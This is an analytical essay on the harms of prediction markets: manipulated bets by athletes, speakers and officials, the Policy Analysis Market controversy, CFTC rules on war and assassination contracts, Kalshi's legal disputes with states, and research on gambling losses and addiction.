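It can be easy for an athlete to fix the outcome of a bet. In 2025 a former top-25 forecaster on Metaculus argued on LessWrong that the rationalists' reply had already failed in sports betting. His main example was Jontay Porter of the Toronto Raptors. In one game in 2024, gamblers could bet on whether Porter would get more or fewer than 4.5 rebounds. He got three, said he was injured and left the court, so his associates won their bets on fewer than 4.5.

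In another game that March, one associate placed an $80,000 combined bet that would have paid $1.1 million if Porter played badly. Its size alarmed the bookmaker, which froze the bet. Porter pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud, and the NBA banned him for life.

The LessWrong writer thought it significant that a man who earned hundreds of thousands of dollars a year did this, and worried about college athletes, who earn much less. But Porter had run up large gambling debts, and prosecutors said he left games early to clear them, so his salary was a poor guide to how tempted he was. A reader of Hanson's post argued that mass gambling, unlike the stock market, does not attract educated people with self-control. That is unfair to many gamblers, but a market open to everyone will include some desperate people.

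The writer also inferred that many other athletes must be getting away with the same thing, since Porter's group was caught only because it bet so much. The case can't show how many, but the prospect of a lifetime ban and likely prosecution did not deter Porter, who could decide a bet by walking off the court.

Speakers can change the outcome of a bet on their own words with almost no effort. In October 2025 Kalshi and Polymarket were running contracts on which words people would say during an earnings call at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call Brian Armstrong, the chief executive, said he had been following the market and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Traders had less than $100,000 at stake, and there is no evidence that Armstrong had bet. He seems to have read out the words as a joke, but everyone who had bet against them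 lost as a result.

The table compares the possible profits with the costs. The bet on a word is an invented example, and the last row assumes that an adviser made the $87,000 bet on Iran and then raised the chance of a strike by 10 points.

| Act | Bet | Profit | Cost to the bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a politician | $850 at 10 cents | $7,650 | A murder investigation and probably life in prison |
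| Leaving a basketball game | $80,000 on a combined bet | About $1 million | The end of a career and a likely prosecution |
| Saying a word | $1,000 at 20 cents | $4,000 | At most some embarrassment |
| Slanting advice to a president | $87,000 at 17 cents | About $51,000 on average | A small risk, since the advice may look sincere |

Alexander's reply works well for murder, which is hard to commit and which the police investigate thoroughly, but badly for bets on rebounds and single words. These meet Hanson's condition because rebounds and words are much easier to influence than a share price. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested comparing the sabotage in each kind of market with the value of the information it produces. By that test, contracts on single words are the easiest to give up, because nobody needs a forecast of the words.

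### Bets that work as bounties

Alexander agrees that it would be bad to run a market on whether someone will burn down the 7-Eleven on Main Street at 3:32 tomorrow morning. He doubts that anyone would bet against the arsonist, but thinks exchanges should avoid such questions anyway.

However, people who want the shop burnt down have a reason to bet against the arsonist. One of Alexander's readers imagined a man offering to bet $50,000 that his ex-wife won't die before their settlement comes due. If she dies, he loses the money to whoever took the bet, so he has in effect offered a bounty for her murder. An exchange that chooses its own questions can refuse this one, but a site where anyone can open a real-money market would have to check every question.

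A criminal can also hide among honest bettors when the event might happen anyway. For example, someone planning to kill a leader can bet that he will leave office, in a market where thousands of people bet on the same question and very few plan to harm him.

### When officials can bet on their own decisions

Suppose a minister must either sign a trade treaty or impose tariffs. Traders expect the treaty, so a contract that pays $1 if he imposes tariffs costs 10 cents. If the minister secretly bets $10,000 on the treaty at 90 cents and signs it, he makes about $1,100. If he bets the same amount on tariffs and imposes them, he makes $90,000.

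Readers of Alexander's January 2026 post on prediction markets argued that an official who can bet on their own decisions gains most by making the choice people least expect. They considered this dangerous, since a choice is often surprising because it is bad. Such an official makes a worse decision because of the bet, whereas an ordinary insider profits from a decision that would have been made anyway.

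One reader replied that traders would anticipate this and pay more for the tariff contract, which would reduce the minister's profit. Suppose the treaty is worth $20,000 to him in reputation. Once the tariff contract costs about 29 cents, betting on tariffs earns him only $20,000 more than betting on the treaty, so he no longer has a reason to prefer tariffs.

But the price can't stay at 29 cents unless he chooses tariffs about 29% of the time. If he never chose them, traders would sell the contract until it became cheap enough to tempt him again. Traders can therefore limit the damage but not remove it, and an accurate price would partly reflect bad decisions that the market had encouraged.

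Another reader thought that a sensible crook would avoid betting on long shots, because a long shot that wins attracts journalists, and colleagues will remember who argued for the strange policy. Someone who made 5% or 10% on many routine decisions would be much harder to catch, and those bets would not change policy. This is a good argument about a senior official who expects to stay in office for years, but it is less reassuring about someone who has debts or who will influence only one big decision.

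Most important decisions also involve many people, so one adviser can change the odds only a little. This makes the bet less profitable, but it also makes the corruption harder to prove, because advisers often disagree for honest reasons.

### The decision to attack Iran

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, suspects this has already happened. In remarks that Futrelle quotes, he said it was likely that some of the people who decided on war with Iran had bet on it. He called this "worse than insider trading".

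The evidence is mostly about timing. Futrelle cites *The New York Times*, which counted more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 in the 24 hours before the attack on 28 February 2026, and at least 16 accounts that each made over $100,000. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) found that between 5 and 6 a.m. UTC, large sums went into bets on an imminent attack. The strikes began at 6:15, 71 minutes after the $87,000 bet.

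These bets are good reason to suspect that somebody knew about the attack. They are very weak evidence that betting influenced the decision, because two countries can't organise a joint attack in an hour, so the decision had almost certainly been made before the bets were placed. An official who wanted to profit by pushing for war would have bought contracts earlier, while the outcome was still open. The contracts had been trading since December, so such bets may exist, but nobody has identified one.

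Murphy had also accused people around President Trump of profiting from the war. Michigan Public's *With boom in prediction markets, some lawmakers worry about how to police* (2026) noted that he cited no evidence and that the White House denied the accusation.

Murphy doesn't need to prove his suspicion to argue that officials shouldn't bet on their own decisions. Governments restrict officials' other financial interests without proving that each one would corrupt them. One of Alexander's readers proposed adding to the oath of office a promise not to bet on official acts. That would be easy to do, and forecasts would lose little except inside information.

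### The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

The most famous fight over betting on violence predates these exchanges. In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on prediction markets, and Hanson helped design the project that became the Policy Analysis Market. Traders would mainly bet on quarterly measures of political instability, military activity and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They would also be able to bet on combinations, such as how unrest in one country would change if American forces left another. The project's website gave a few examples of more dramatic events, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan.

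On 28 July 2003, two Democratic senators, Byron Dorgan and Ron Wyden, attacked the plan in front of reporters. Dorgan asked whether the king would appreciate learning that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had traded.

Hanson's list, *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, shows how the press described the market. A television interview in March was titled "Trading war futures" and caused no scandal. After the senators spoke, CNN's financial channel ran "Pentagon Scraps Terror Futures Trading Market", and Fox News ran "Future Horrors". The market became known as "terrorism futures", although most of the planned questions were about other things.

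In *The Policy Analysis Market*, Hanson (2007) defended the market, which he called "a thwarted experiment", arguing that the public had judged it by a few unrepresentative examples and that the bets would have been too small to pay for an attack. This largely answers the fear that terrorists would have profited.

He also tried to show statistically that better-informed journalists had agreed with him. The blog post *terrorism futures* quotes the abstract of his draft, in which he checked 396 articles for six signs of an informed writer. These included the article's length, how long after the scandal it appeared, and whether it mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge. Articles with more of these signs gave a more favourable impression of the market.

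The result suggests that the first reports were hasty. It is weak evidence that the cancellation was a mistake, because people with first-hand knowledge of the project had often built it themselves. Knowing more about the design also can't settle whether a government should take bets on the overthrow of a friendly king. Dorgan's question was about the insult of such a bet, which small stakes don't reduce.

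### Whether it is wrong to profit from death

The philosopher Michael Sandel gives the best-known version of this objection in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). He discusses the Policy Analysis Market alongside "death pools", in which people bet on which celebrities will die within the year. Sandel objects to death pools, even if they put no celebrity in danger, because the players treat someone's death as entertainment and a chance to make money. He thinks this habit coarsens their attitude to other people.

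Defenders reply that society already lets people profit from misfortune. Life insurance pays when someone dies, and shares in arms manufacturers often rise when a war begins. Few people think worse of a widow who collects on a policy or of a pension fund that owns defence stocks.

The comparison with life insurance is the weaker one. A family that receives a payout has usually lost an income as well as a person, so the money makes up for a loss, while most people who bet on a foreign leader's death have no loss to make up for. The law also tries to keep insurance separate from gambling. Britain has barred people since 1774 from insuring the life of someone in whose survival they have no interest, after gamblers took out policies on famous people.

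Defence stocks are a harder case for Sandel's side. Someone who buys shares in a missile maker the day before a war profits from the war and may lose nothing in it. Critics can answer that the shares help to finance a company whose products may also prevent wars, and that most shareholders aren't hoping for one. But these answers hardly apply to a trader who buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon. Either that trade is distasteful too, or distaste isn't a good enough reason to forbid a trade.

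Sandel can accept the first option. He also criticises investors who buy dying people's life insurance policies and earn more the sooner those people die. Pointing out that such trades are legal therefore doesn't answer him, since he thinks some of them are wrong too.

A better reply is that the information could save lives. Polymarket called its war markets "invaluable" and said that people affected by the attacks had found answers there that television could not give them. Somebody deciding whether to leave a city may well care more about good odds than about the motives of the people who set them. But Fan and colleagues found that prices often gave little warning of sudden attacks, so this benefit is uncertain. Many contracts that people find offensive, such as celebrity death pools, don't have this benefit because nobody needs them to plan for the future.

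In October 2026 Polymarket withdrew a contract on whether seven men accused of raping a student in 2024 would face criminal charges, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Polymarket удалила ставки на исход дела об изнасиловании студентки Корнеллского университета* (2026). The bets came after the alleged crime, so they could not have encouraged it. The strongest complaint is that strangers were making a game of the student's suffering, and it's hard to see what public benefit would have outweighed that.

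### Which war and death contracts are allowed

The law firm Cahill explains that a 2011 CFTC rule banned contracts on terrorism, assassination and war but did not define those terms. The rule also did not require the agency to find that a contract was against the public interest, although the 2010 law calls for such a finding.

Kalshi says it does not allow betting on death, but such bets are hard to separate from others. It took $54 million in bets on when Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. Futrelle reports that when an air strike killed him on 28 February, Kalshi cancelled the bets and issued refunds, angering the people who had predicted his removal.

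In June the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed broad definitions of war and assassination. A contract on a single Russian missile strike on Kyiv would count as involving war, even if no one had declared war, but a contract on the price of oil would not, even though wars affect the price. A contract on whether Maduro would be out of office by some date would count as involving assassination unless its terms excluded assassination, which the exchange could do by paying only if he lost an election, resigned, left by agreement or constitutional removal, or died naturally.

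Such wording doesn't remove the incentive completely. Alexander's imaginary doctor could still collect if he made the poisoning look like an illness. If murder doesn't count as leaving office, people who bet that the leader would stay could win when somebody kills him. Refunds have a similar problem, because whoever was about to lose gets their money back. Paying both sides the last price before the death would leave bettors much less to gain from it.

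The CFTC supported its proposal with both of the usual objections, that these contracts could encourage violence and that profiting from a possible assassination is against the public interest. It added that anyone who learns of a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading on it, and that attackers could bet against their own attack to make the target look safe. Its claim that the contracts have very little informational value is too sweeping, since Schwarz found that demand for useful forecasts was healthiest in markets on wars and similar risks.

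Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported that the CFTC approved the rule on 4 December. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) says the rule does not automatically ban the contracts it covers. The CFTC can review each one for up to 90 days, or longer if the exchange agrees, and expects to reject the overwhelming majority of those that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. If it issues no order in time, the contract may stay listed. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

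It applies to exchanges registered with the CFTC, and the agency notes that the soldier in the Maduro case allegedly traded on an unregistered platform. Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would also cover offshore platforms. *Murphy, Casar Introduce Bicameral Bill to Ban Prediction Markets on Government Actions*, from Murphy's office, says the bill would cut off payments to illegal platforms and punish people in the United States who run or promote them. The document also cites a poll in which about 80% of voters opposed betting on terrorism or political assassinations.

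The bill would also ban bets on government actions in general and on any event whose outcome somebody knows or controls. This would end contracts on military strikes and on whether a speaker will say certain words. Read literally, the bill would also end contracts on tariffs, even though importers have good reason to follow these contracts and they give nobody a reason to kill.

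## Gambling losses and addiction

People who trade on Kalshi and Polymarket can lose money they need, even though most contracts there give nobody a reason to hurt a stranger. In his 2022 *Prediction Market FAQ* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered "Yes, sort of" when addressing whether prediction markets are gambling, and whether gambling is bad and addictive.

### The argument that markets add little harm

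Alexander argued that most countries allow some kinds of gambling that have social value and aren't too addictive, such as trading stocks and commodity futures. He thought prediction markets were more like these than like casinos. People who wanted to gamble could already buy cryptocurrency, trade stocks on the app Robinhood or, in 20 states, bet on sport online with companies such as DraftKings. All of these seemed to him more addictive and less useful than prediction markets. He concluded that promoting prediction markets wouldn't make the gambling problem much worse, and that their usefulness would outweigh the added harm. He said people who were still worried could stick to play money.

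How much harm a prediction market adds depends on what its customers would otherwise have done. Suppose it attracts 100 people, who each lose $400 a year on it. If 90 of them would have lost $500 a year at a sportsbook, they save $9,000 in total. The other 10 would not have gambled at all, and they lose $4,000, so total losses fall by $5,000. If only 40 come from sportsbooks, they save $4,000 while the 60 new gamblers lose $24,000, and total losses rise by $20,000. Alexander did not estimate how many customers would be new to gambling, but the number hardly mattered in 2022, when PredictIt capped bets at $850 and Kalshi was small.

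Alexander's comparison with the stock market is weak even by the FAQ's figures. The FAQ puts the average return on stocks at about 4% a year, because businesses grow. The average return on a prediction market is zero before fees. Alexander says this makes prediction markets no different from "other zero-sum games like sports betting", which is much less reassuring than the comparison with stocks. Play money doesn't help much either, since a compulsive gambler is unlikely to be satisfied with points.

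### How much of the trading is on sport

By January 2026, Alexander was calling the business "mostly degenerate gambling, especially sports betting". In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026), he said sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and thought the difference was probably due to regulation. Some of Polymarket's other trading was no more useful, such as the $686,000 traded on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week. Chernikova's later figure of about 85% for Kalshi also includes combos.

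Estimates of sport's share of trading differ partly because they cover different periods. Sport will make up more of the trading in a month of the football season than in a month before an election. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) sorts all of Polymarket's trading from 2021 to March 2026 into nine categories, which gives the 2024 election far more weight than an estimate based on a recent month would.

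Fake trades are another problem. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial' Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports Columbia University researchers' estimate that an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years came from customers rapidly buying and selling the same contracts. If those trades cluster in one subject, that subject's share will look too large. This makes Polymarket's 37% quite uncertain but doesn't affect Kalshi's figures.

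Alexander's FAQ described prediction markets as less addictive and more useful than DraftKings. Most of Kalshi's trading is now on the same games that DraftKings offers, so the claim is no longer well supported for most of Kalshi's business.

### How a bet on football became a federal matter

In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sports betting, leaving American states free to decide whether to allow it. Most have since legalised some form of it, and roughly 30 allow it online. Kalshi has offered sports contracts even in states that never legalised sports betting, such as Utah.

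Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are swaps under federal derivatives law, because a football game has economic consequences for broadcasters, sponsors and hotels. It also argues that only the CFTC may regulate swaps on a registered exchange. If that is right, a state cannot ban a Kalshi contract on the Super Bowl, just as it cannot ban wheat futures. An exchange can also list a new contract by certifying for itself that the contract follows the rules, so Kalshi didn't need approval in advance.

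The states reply that a contract on a game is a bet, whatever the exchange calls it. Two federal appeals courts have agreed. CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reports that the Ninth Circuit, in the Nevada case, found that Kalshi's contracts are sports bets and not swaps. A month later, a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel let Ohio and Tennessee enforce their gambling laws against the company. *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the panel ruled that the contracts don't count as swaps and that federal law doesn't protect Kalshi from state gambling rules.

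A third appeals court has sided with Kalshi. By early November the losing sides had filed three petitions with the Supreme Court. In *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) expected the justices to take up the question, perhaps in the current term. Kalshi accepts that the lower courts disagree but wants the justices to wait for a new CFTC rule, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026).

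Minnesota went furthest, making it a crime to create or run a prediction market, or to help administer nearly any activity connected to one. A few days before the law was due to take effect on 1 August 2026, Judge Katherine Menendez blocked it while the lawsuit continues, because she thought the CFTC, Kalshi and Polymarket were likely to win. Levy (2026), in *Minnesota's first-in-the-nation law banning prediction markets is halted in federal court*, quotes the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, who calls the markets "gambling, plain and simple" and is still defending the law. Menendez ruled before the Ninth and Sixth Circuits did, but their decisions don't bind a judge in Minnesota.

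Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies in late October. As Vladeck recounts, the CFTC had sued Utah a day earlier to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

The CFTC is also trying to settle the matter by regulation. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the agency issued a rule that removes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed another that would add event contracts to it. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the move as an effort to put contracts on sport, politics and culture beyond state authority.

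Under Kalshi's theory, every bet on a game is a swap, so DraftKings would have been breaking federal law by selling swaps to the public without a registered exchange. The exemption for sportsbooks avoids this result, but it also draws attention to how similar the two products are. Under the CFTC's approach, the same bet on the same game counts as a federal derivative on a prediction market but as gambling at a sportsbook.

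The rule on war and assassination that the CFTC approved on 4 December also covers sport. According to EconoTimes, it lets the agency review contracts on "gaming", which includes recreational activities with established rules whose outcomes depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. The CFTC expects to reject most contracts on war but has said nothing similar about sport. In a review, it will consider a contract's value for hedging and price discovery, the risk of manipulation, settlement problems, the misuse of secret information, and the strain on compliance systems, but the list does not include customers' losses or addiction.

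A separate proposal that does deal with ordinary customers would tighten the rules on marketing and incentives (Mitic, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Tighter Rules for Prediction Market Trading*). It would also make exchanges liable for marketing that others do for them (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges*). The proposal would add a registered broker where retail customers now deal directly with a clearing house.

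The legal fight matters to Alexander's argument because he assumed that people who wanted to gamble already could. In the 20 or so states without legal online sports betting, Kalshi had no legal betting apps to take customers from, so you would expect the largest share of new gamblers there. Some residents were surely gambling already, since they could buy cryptocurrency or use an illegal bookmaker.

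### Who wins and who loses on Polymarket

The best evidence on prediction markets themselves comes from Polymarket, because its trades are on a public blockchain. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire et al., 2026) analyzes 588 million trades worth $67 billion. Among users who came out ahead, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. About 69% of traders have lost money since 2022, according to Bloomberg's summary of the study. *You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket* (Edelstein, 2026) gives different figures for the same study, with 70.8% of users losing money and the top 1% taking 84% of the gains. A separate study by Gomez-Cram's team had also found that about two-thirds of accounts lost money.

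The winners mostly placed limit orders, which stay open at a set price until somebody accepts it, while the losers placed market orders, which are filled at whatever price is on offer. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' results. They found that traders who did well in one month were modestly more likely to do well in the next, but warn that this may be due more to which traders stayed in the sample than to skill.

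Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, examined all of the roughly two million accounts active on Polymarket between the start of 2025 and April 2026. More than 100,000 had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had made that much. Nearly half had won or lost less than $10. Accounts that were probably automated, judging by how often they traded, made a combined $131 million, and the other accounts lost the same amount in total.

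The $131 million averages about $65 per account across two million accounts. Most people who try Polymarket therefore lose little, and the serious losses fall on about one account in twenty. Blockchain data don't show whether a $1,000 loss was someone's entertainment budget for a year or their rent for a month, and one person may own several accounts.

Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor who studied the same market, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the bots but still lost money because they bought late and at poor prices. For example, someone who pays 90 cents for contracts that win 85% of the time is usually right but loses an average of 5 cents on each one. Such a trader may well remember mostly winning and could take a long time to notice that they are losing money.

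FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* analysis, based on Akey and colleagues' research, which found that Polymarket users lose money at about the same rate as customers of online sportsbooks. The sportsbook figures came from Britain's gambling regulator. Kalshi does not publish its customers' trades as Polymarket does. Analysts at the bank Citizens estimated that Kalshi's users lose proportionately more than people who use sports betting apps, but Kalshi rejected their analysis, as Silverman and colleagues note.

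Blockchain records of traders' losses don't measure addiction. Most people who buy lottery or cinema tickets also end up with less money, and few of them are addicted. Researchers would need surveys of traders or records from clinics to find out how many customers have lost control of their betting.

### What legal betting did to household finances

Researchers know much more about online sports betting than about prediction markets, because states legalised it at different times. They can compare changes in people's finances in states that legalised it with changes over the same years in states that had not. If the two groups followed similar trends before legalisation and diverged afterwards, betting is a likely cause.

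Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, did this with the credit records of about 7 million Americans. According to a summary of the working paper by Hollenbeck, legalisation was followed by:

- a rise of roughly 28% in bankruptcies
- an 8% rise in debt passed to collection agencies
- a fall of about 1% in credit scores
- more missed car payments and more loans taken out to consolidate debts

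Banks reacted by cutting credit card limits, and three years after legalisation fewer people were behind on their card payments, probably because they could no longer borrow as much. The researchers found no sign that the two groups of states had been diverging before legalisation. However, the design can't rule out the effects of other changes in the legalising states at the same time. Many of them legalised betting around the pandemic, when state economies were changing in unusual ways.

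Another study, *Gambling Away Stability*, found that households' investments fell by about $50 a quarter after legalisation, or 14% of the $360 average. Spending on other gambling didn't fall, so the betting money apparently came out of savings. The estimate averages over all households, including those that never bet. If a third of households bet, the drop is about $600 a year for each of them, which looks too large to come from betting losses alone. The economist Alex Tabarrok also thought some of the study's detailed results seemed too strong.

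A third study found that when a home team unexpectedly lost, domestic violence rose by 9% that day where sports betting was legal, with some effect afterward.

### A former bettor changes his mind

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), a well-known rationalist writer, brought these studies to a rationalist audience in *The Online Sports Gambling Experiment Has Failed*. He was once heavily involved in sports betting, which he says benefited him greatly. He had hoped that legalisation would do more good than harm, but concluded that it was "a huge mistake".

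He checked the bankruptcy figure against what he knew of the industry. About 0.16% of American adults go bankrupt in a typical year, so a 28% rise means roughly one extra bankruptcy a year for every 2,200 adults, or about 100,000 nationwide. He estimated that ordinary bettors were losing about $7 billion a year, or $70,000 for each extra bankruptcy. He estimated that each bankruptcy cost society around $200,000, almost three times the amount lost.

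Mowshowitz was sceptical of the 28% rise in bankruptcies, with good reason. Even if the people who went bankrupt accounted for half of all the losses, they would have lost only $35,000 each. That is enough to ruin many households, but a 28% rise would require the losses to be extremely concentrated, or many of the bettors to have been close to bankruptcy already. His conclusion doesn't depend on the full 28%, because on his figures a 10% rise would still cost society about as much as the sportsbooks took from ordinary bettors.

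He also objects to sportsbooks restricting customers who win and offering bonuses to those who lose heavily. Some professional gamblers therefore pretend to be addicts. One had a bot log in to his accounts every night between 2 and 4 a.m., so that he would look like someone who couldn't sleep without checking his bets. Another kept requesting withdrawals and then cancelling them.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied that betting is ordinary consumption, like buying Taylor Swift tickets, and that nobody should assume people need protection from it. Mowshowitz is generally very sympathetic to this view and agrees that most bettors probably get their money's worth, but he thinks a small benefit to most people can't make up for a disaster for the rest. The evidence on savings fits Tabarrok's argument poorly, because we would expect people who simply prefer a new entertainment to cut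 back on their old ones rather than save less. But the savings study also has the least believable effect size.

Mowshowitz would keep betting legal but make people go to a physical place, perhaps a sports bar, to bet any significant amount. He distinguishes between a vice that is legal, advertised and always available on a phone, and one that is legal but slightly inconvenient to get. The distinction weakens Alexander's argument, which treats gambling as either available or not. A person who could always have driven to a casino may still start gambling once an app sends notifications to their phone.

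### How far this carries over to prediction markets

The studies of sports betting are good evidence about Kalshi's sports contracts, since customers use their phones to bet on the same games. These studies estimate what happens when online betting reaches a state that lacked it, which is close to what Kalshi did in Utah. In states where DraftKings was already legal, many of Kalshi's customers have probably switched from another app, so the extra harm should be much smaller.

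It would still be a mistake to apply the 28% figure to Kalshi, because prices may be better on an exchange. According to slides by the economist Tyler Ransom, sportsbooks keep about 5% of the money bet before a game and 15–25% of the money bet during one. A customer who pays less for each bet loses money more slowly, although someone who can't stop may place more bets.

Combos could cancel out this advantage. A bettor who loses an average of 5% on a single bet would lose an average of about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) on a combo of four such bets. Stanford IFDM's *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026), a policy brief based on a field experiment, found that errors of judgement drive combos more than they drive other bets.

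The studies provide much less evidence about contracts on elections or inflation. Mowshowitz exempts most prediction markets from his criticism, and thinks they would be safe even if they became far more popular. He blames the harm of sports betting on the daily supply of events, the quick payouts and the heavy coverage of sport in media that ordinary people already follow. An election contract that settles in a year has few of these features. But Polymarket's contract on the price of Bitcoin settled every five minutes, faster than almost any sports bet, so his exemption has to depend on the type of contract rather than the type of company that sells it.

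Kalshi's legal strategy also makes its effects harder to study. Researchers could measure the harm from sportsbooks only because some states waited to legalize them. If a product reaches every state at once under federal law, researchers have no comparison group, unless courts let states such as Nevada and Ohio keep it out.

### The public health argument

Packin and Rabinovitz raised prediction markets as a public health problem in *Science* in April 2026. Ayesha Khan, a medical student, argues in Undark's *Prediction Markets Make a Bet Against Public Health* that the platforms make gambling feel like analysis, because customers "trade" instead of betting and the odds look like data. This encourages the illusion of control, a belief common in gambling disorders that skill can master chance. It may also hide a gambling problem, because a family that would worry about someone losing sleep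 over a football bet may not worry about someone who keeps checking election odds.

Khan relies heavily on Timothy Fong, a Los Angeles psychiatrist who has studied gambling disorder for more than twenty years. He told her that patients who struggle with prediction markets show the same pattern as other gamblers, including secrecy, growing losses and attempts to win the money back. He also thinks that when CNN shows Kalshi's odds, viewers see less danger in betting and become more likely to try it. He expects people aged 16 to 24 and people with mental illness or money problems to be among the first to start betting.

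Khan gives no figure for how many people are addicted to prediction markets, and most of the numbers in her article are about other kinds of gambling. In a 2025 poll, 22% of Americans and 48% of men aged 18 to 49 had an account with an online sportsbook. Of the bettors, 52% had chased their losses, 20% had lost more money than they could afford, and only 9% had ever sought help. The National Council on Problem Gambling estimates that 2.5 million American adults have severe problems with gambling of any kind.

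Fong's observations show that such patients exist but not how common they are, because a psychiatrist sees only people who seek treatment. His claim about CNN is plausible but untested in the article. Khan's point about the illusion of control has slightly more support. Charles Martineau, who wrote the Polymarket study with Akey and others, told Bloomberg that his students had been obsessed with prediction markets for a year and were surprised to learn how few traders make money. The illusion may also be harder to dispel than with a slot machine, because a few traders do win through skill.

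### Whether an exchange is different from a casino

Kalshi says it is an exchange, not a casino. A sportsbook keeps what its customers lose, but an exchange charges a fee whoever wins, so it has no reason to expel people who win or seek out people who lose. This is an advantage over the sportsbooks Mowshowitz describes, and it makes prices more accurate because skilled traders can stay.

Using an exchange is less of an advantage for beginners. A sportsbook's customers play against its margin, and the sportsbook excludes most experts, whereas beginners on an exchange trade against those experts. Silverman and colleagues conclude that automated traders now largely play the role of the house on Polymarket. Vladeck notes that Kalshi itself sometimes takes part in the trades it arranges.

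The exchange also earns more when people trade more, and compulsive gamblers trade a lot, so it has a financial reason to keep them trading even though it doesn't need them to lose. Khan points out that prediction markets may escape the warning labels, spending limits and age checks that sportsbooks have to provide. If Kalshi's customers are safer than a sportsbook's, the reason is its prices and how it treats winners, and Kalshi could keep both while accepting the same protections.

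### Hanson's case for letting people try

Hanson is not much bothered by gambling for fun. In *How Limit "Gambling"?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he points out that society lets people take enormous gambles on careers in acting or sport, and that the law once banned stocks, options, futures and insurance as gambling. He suspects that some opponents dislike the rowdiness of gambling, and that businesses already profiting from gamblers are happy to help these opponents keep out competitors. He therefore leans towards allowing new kinds of bet for a while, even when they look doubtful, in case they turn out to be valuable.

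Since many voters worry about gambling more than he does, he also offers them a way to decide which bets to allow. He says bets do more harm when they are easy to make, settle quickly and concern subjects ordinary people feel they understand, and when people cannot commit themselves to stopping. They do more good when they concern technical questions that take a long time to settle, or help people insure against risks and make decisions.

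By these standards, a bet on tonight's basketball game is close to the worst case. Hanson's test therefore supports contracts on tariffs or a new drug but gives little support to most of what Kalshi sells. A regulator who followed it could restrict only sports contracts. One reader suggested a simpler rule, to allow only bets that take at least 24 hours to settle. This would end the five-minute Bitcoin contract and bets placed during a game, but people could still place a bet on Friday for Sunday's football.

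Hanson's proposal for a trial is reasonable, but a trial needs someone who measures the results and can stop it. Sports betting had something like a trial, and the results were bad enough to change Mowshowitz's mind. Kalshi's sports contracts are the same bet in a new legal form, so it's fair to count the evidence from sports betting against them from the start.

Hanson also supports tools that let people bar themselves from gambling, or let those close to them set limits. One reader wrote that he needed to put himself on a list that would forcibly keep him from gambling, because not everybody's mind is "as invulnerable to traps" as Hanson's. The Stanford brief found that some bettors want to cut down and can't, and that the voluntary limits and reports of past losses sportsbooks now offer are largely ineffective.

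A stricter tool, such as Denmark's ROFUS register, might work better. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay explained that anyone can use it to ban themselves from every gambling company in the country, temporarily or permanently, and cannot reverse the ban. Hanson would prefer to put the restriction close to the person rather than at every place they might gamble. A block on someone's bank account, for example, could also stop payments to offshore sites that ignore a national register. But it would do little about a platform that takes cryptocurrency, as Polymarket's international site does.

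## Who pays for the forecasts and whether they need gamblers

A national register like Denmark's would protect compulsive gamblers but also cut off some of the money that pays for accurate prices. An event contract creates no money, and the exchange takes a fee, so customers as a group get back less than they put in. If a trader spends a week studying a question and earns $5,000 by correcting the price, that money comes from other customers.

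About two-thirds of Polymarket accounts lose money, and roughly 3% seem to keep the prices accurate, so the losses seem to fund the forecasts. If they do, protecting the losers makes the forecasts worse, and supporters have to say whose losses they are willing to accept. An exchange can reduce the losses and keep its forecasts if the losses are only a side effect.

A 2022 blog post, *The Cost Of Efficient Markets*, compares prediction markets with the stock market, where analysts also earn a living by finding wrong prices. If every index-fund investor gives up 0.1% a year by not thinking about prices, that pays for many analysts, and the investors hardly notice because the companies they own are growing. In a prediction market, somebody has to lose money outright, year after year. The blogger doubted that enough people would, since other kinds of gambling were better at getting people addicted,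 but sports contracts have since attracted bettors who do.

### Why people who only want profit would not trade

The no-trade theorem, a result in financial economics, explains why skilled traders mostly wouldn't bet against one another in a market without customers who lose money.

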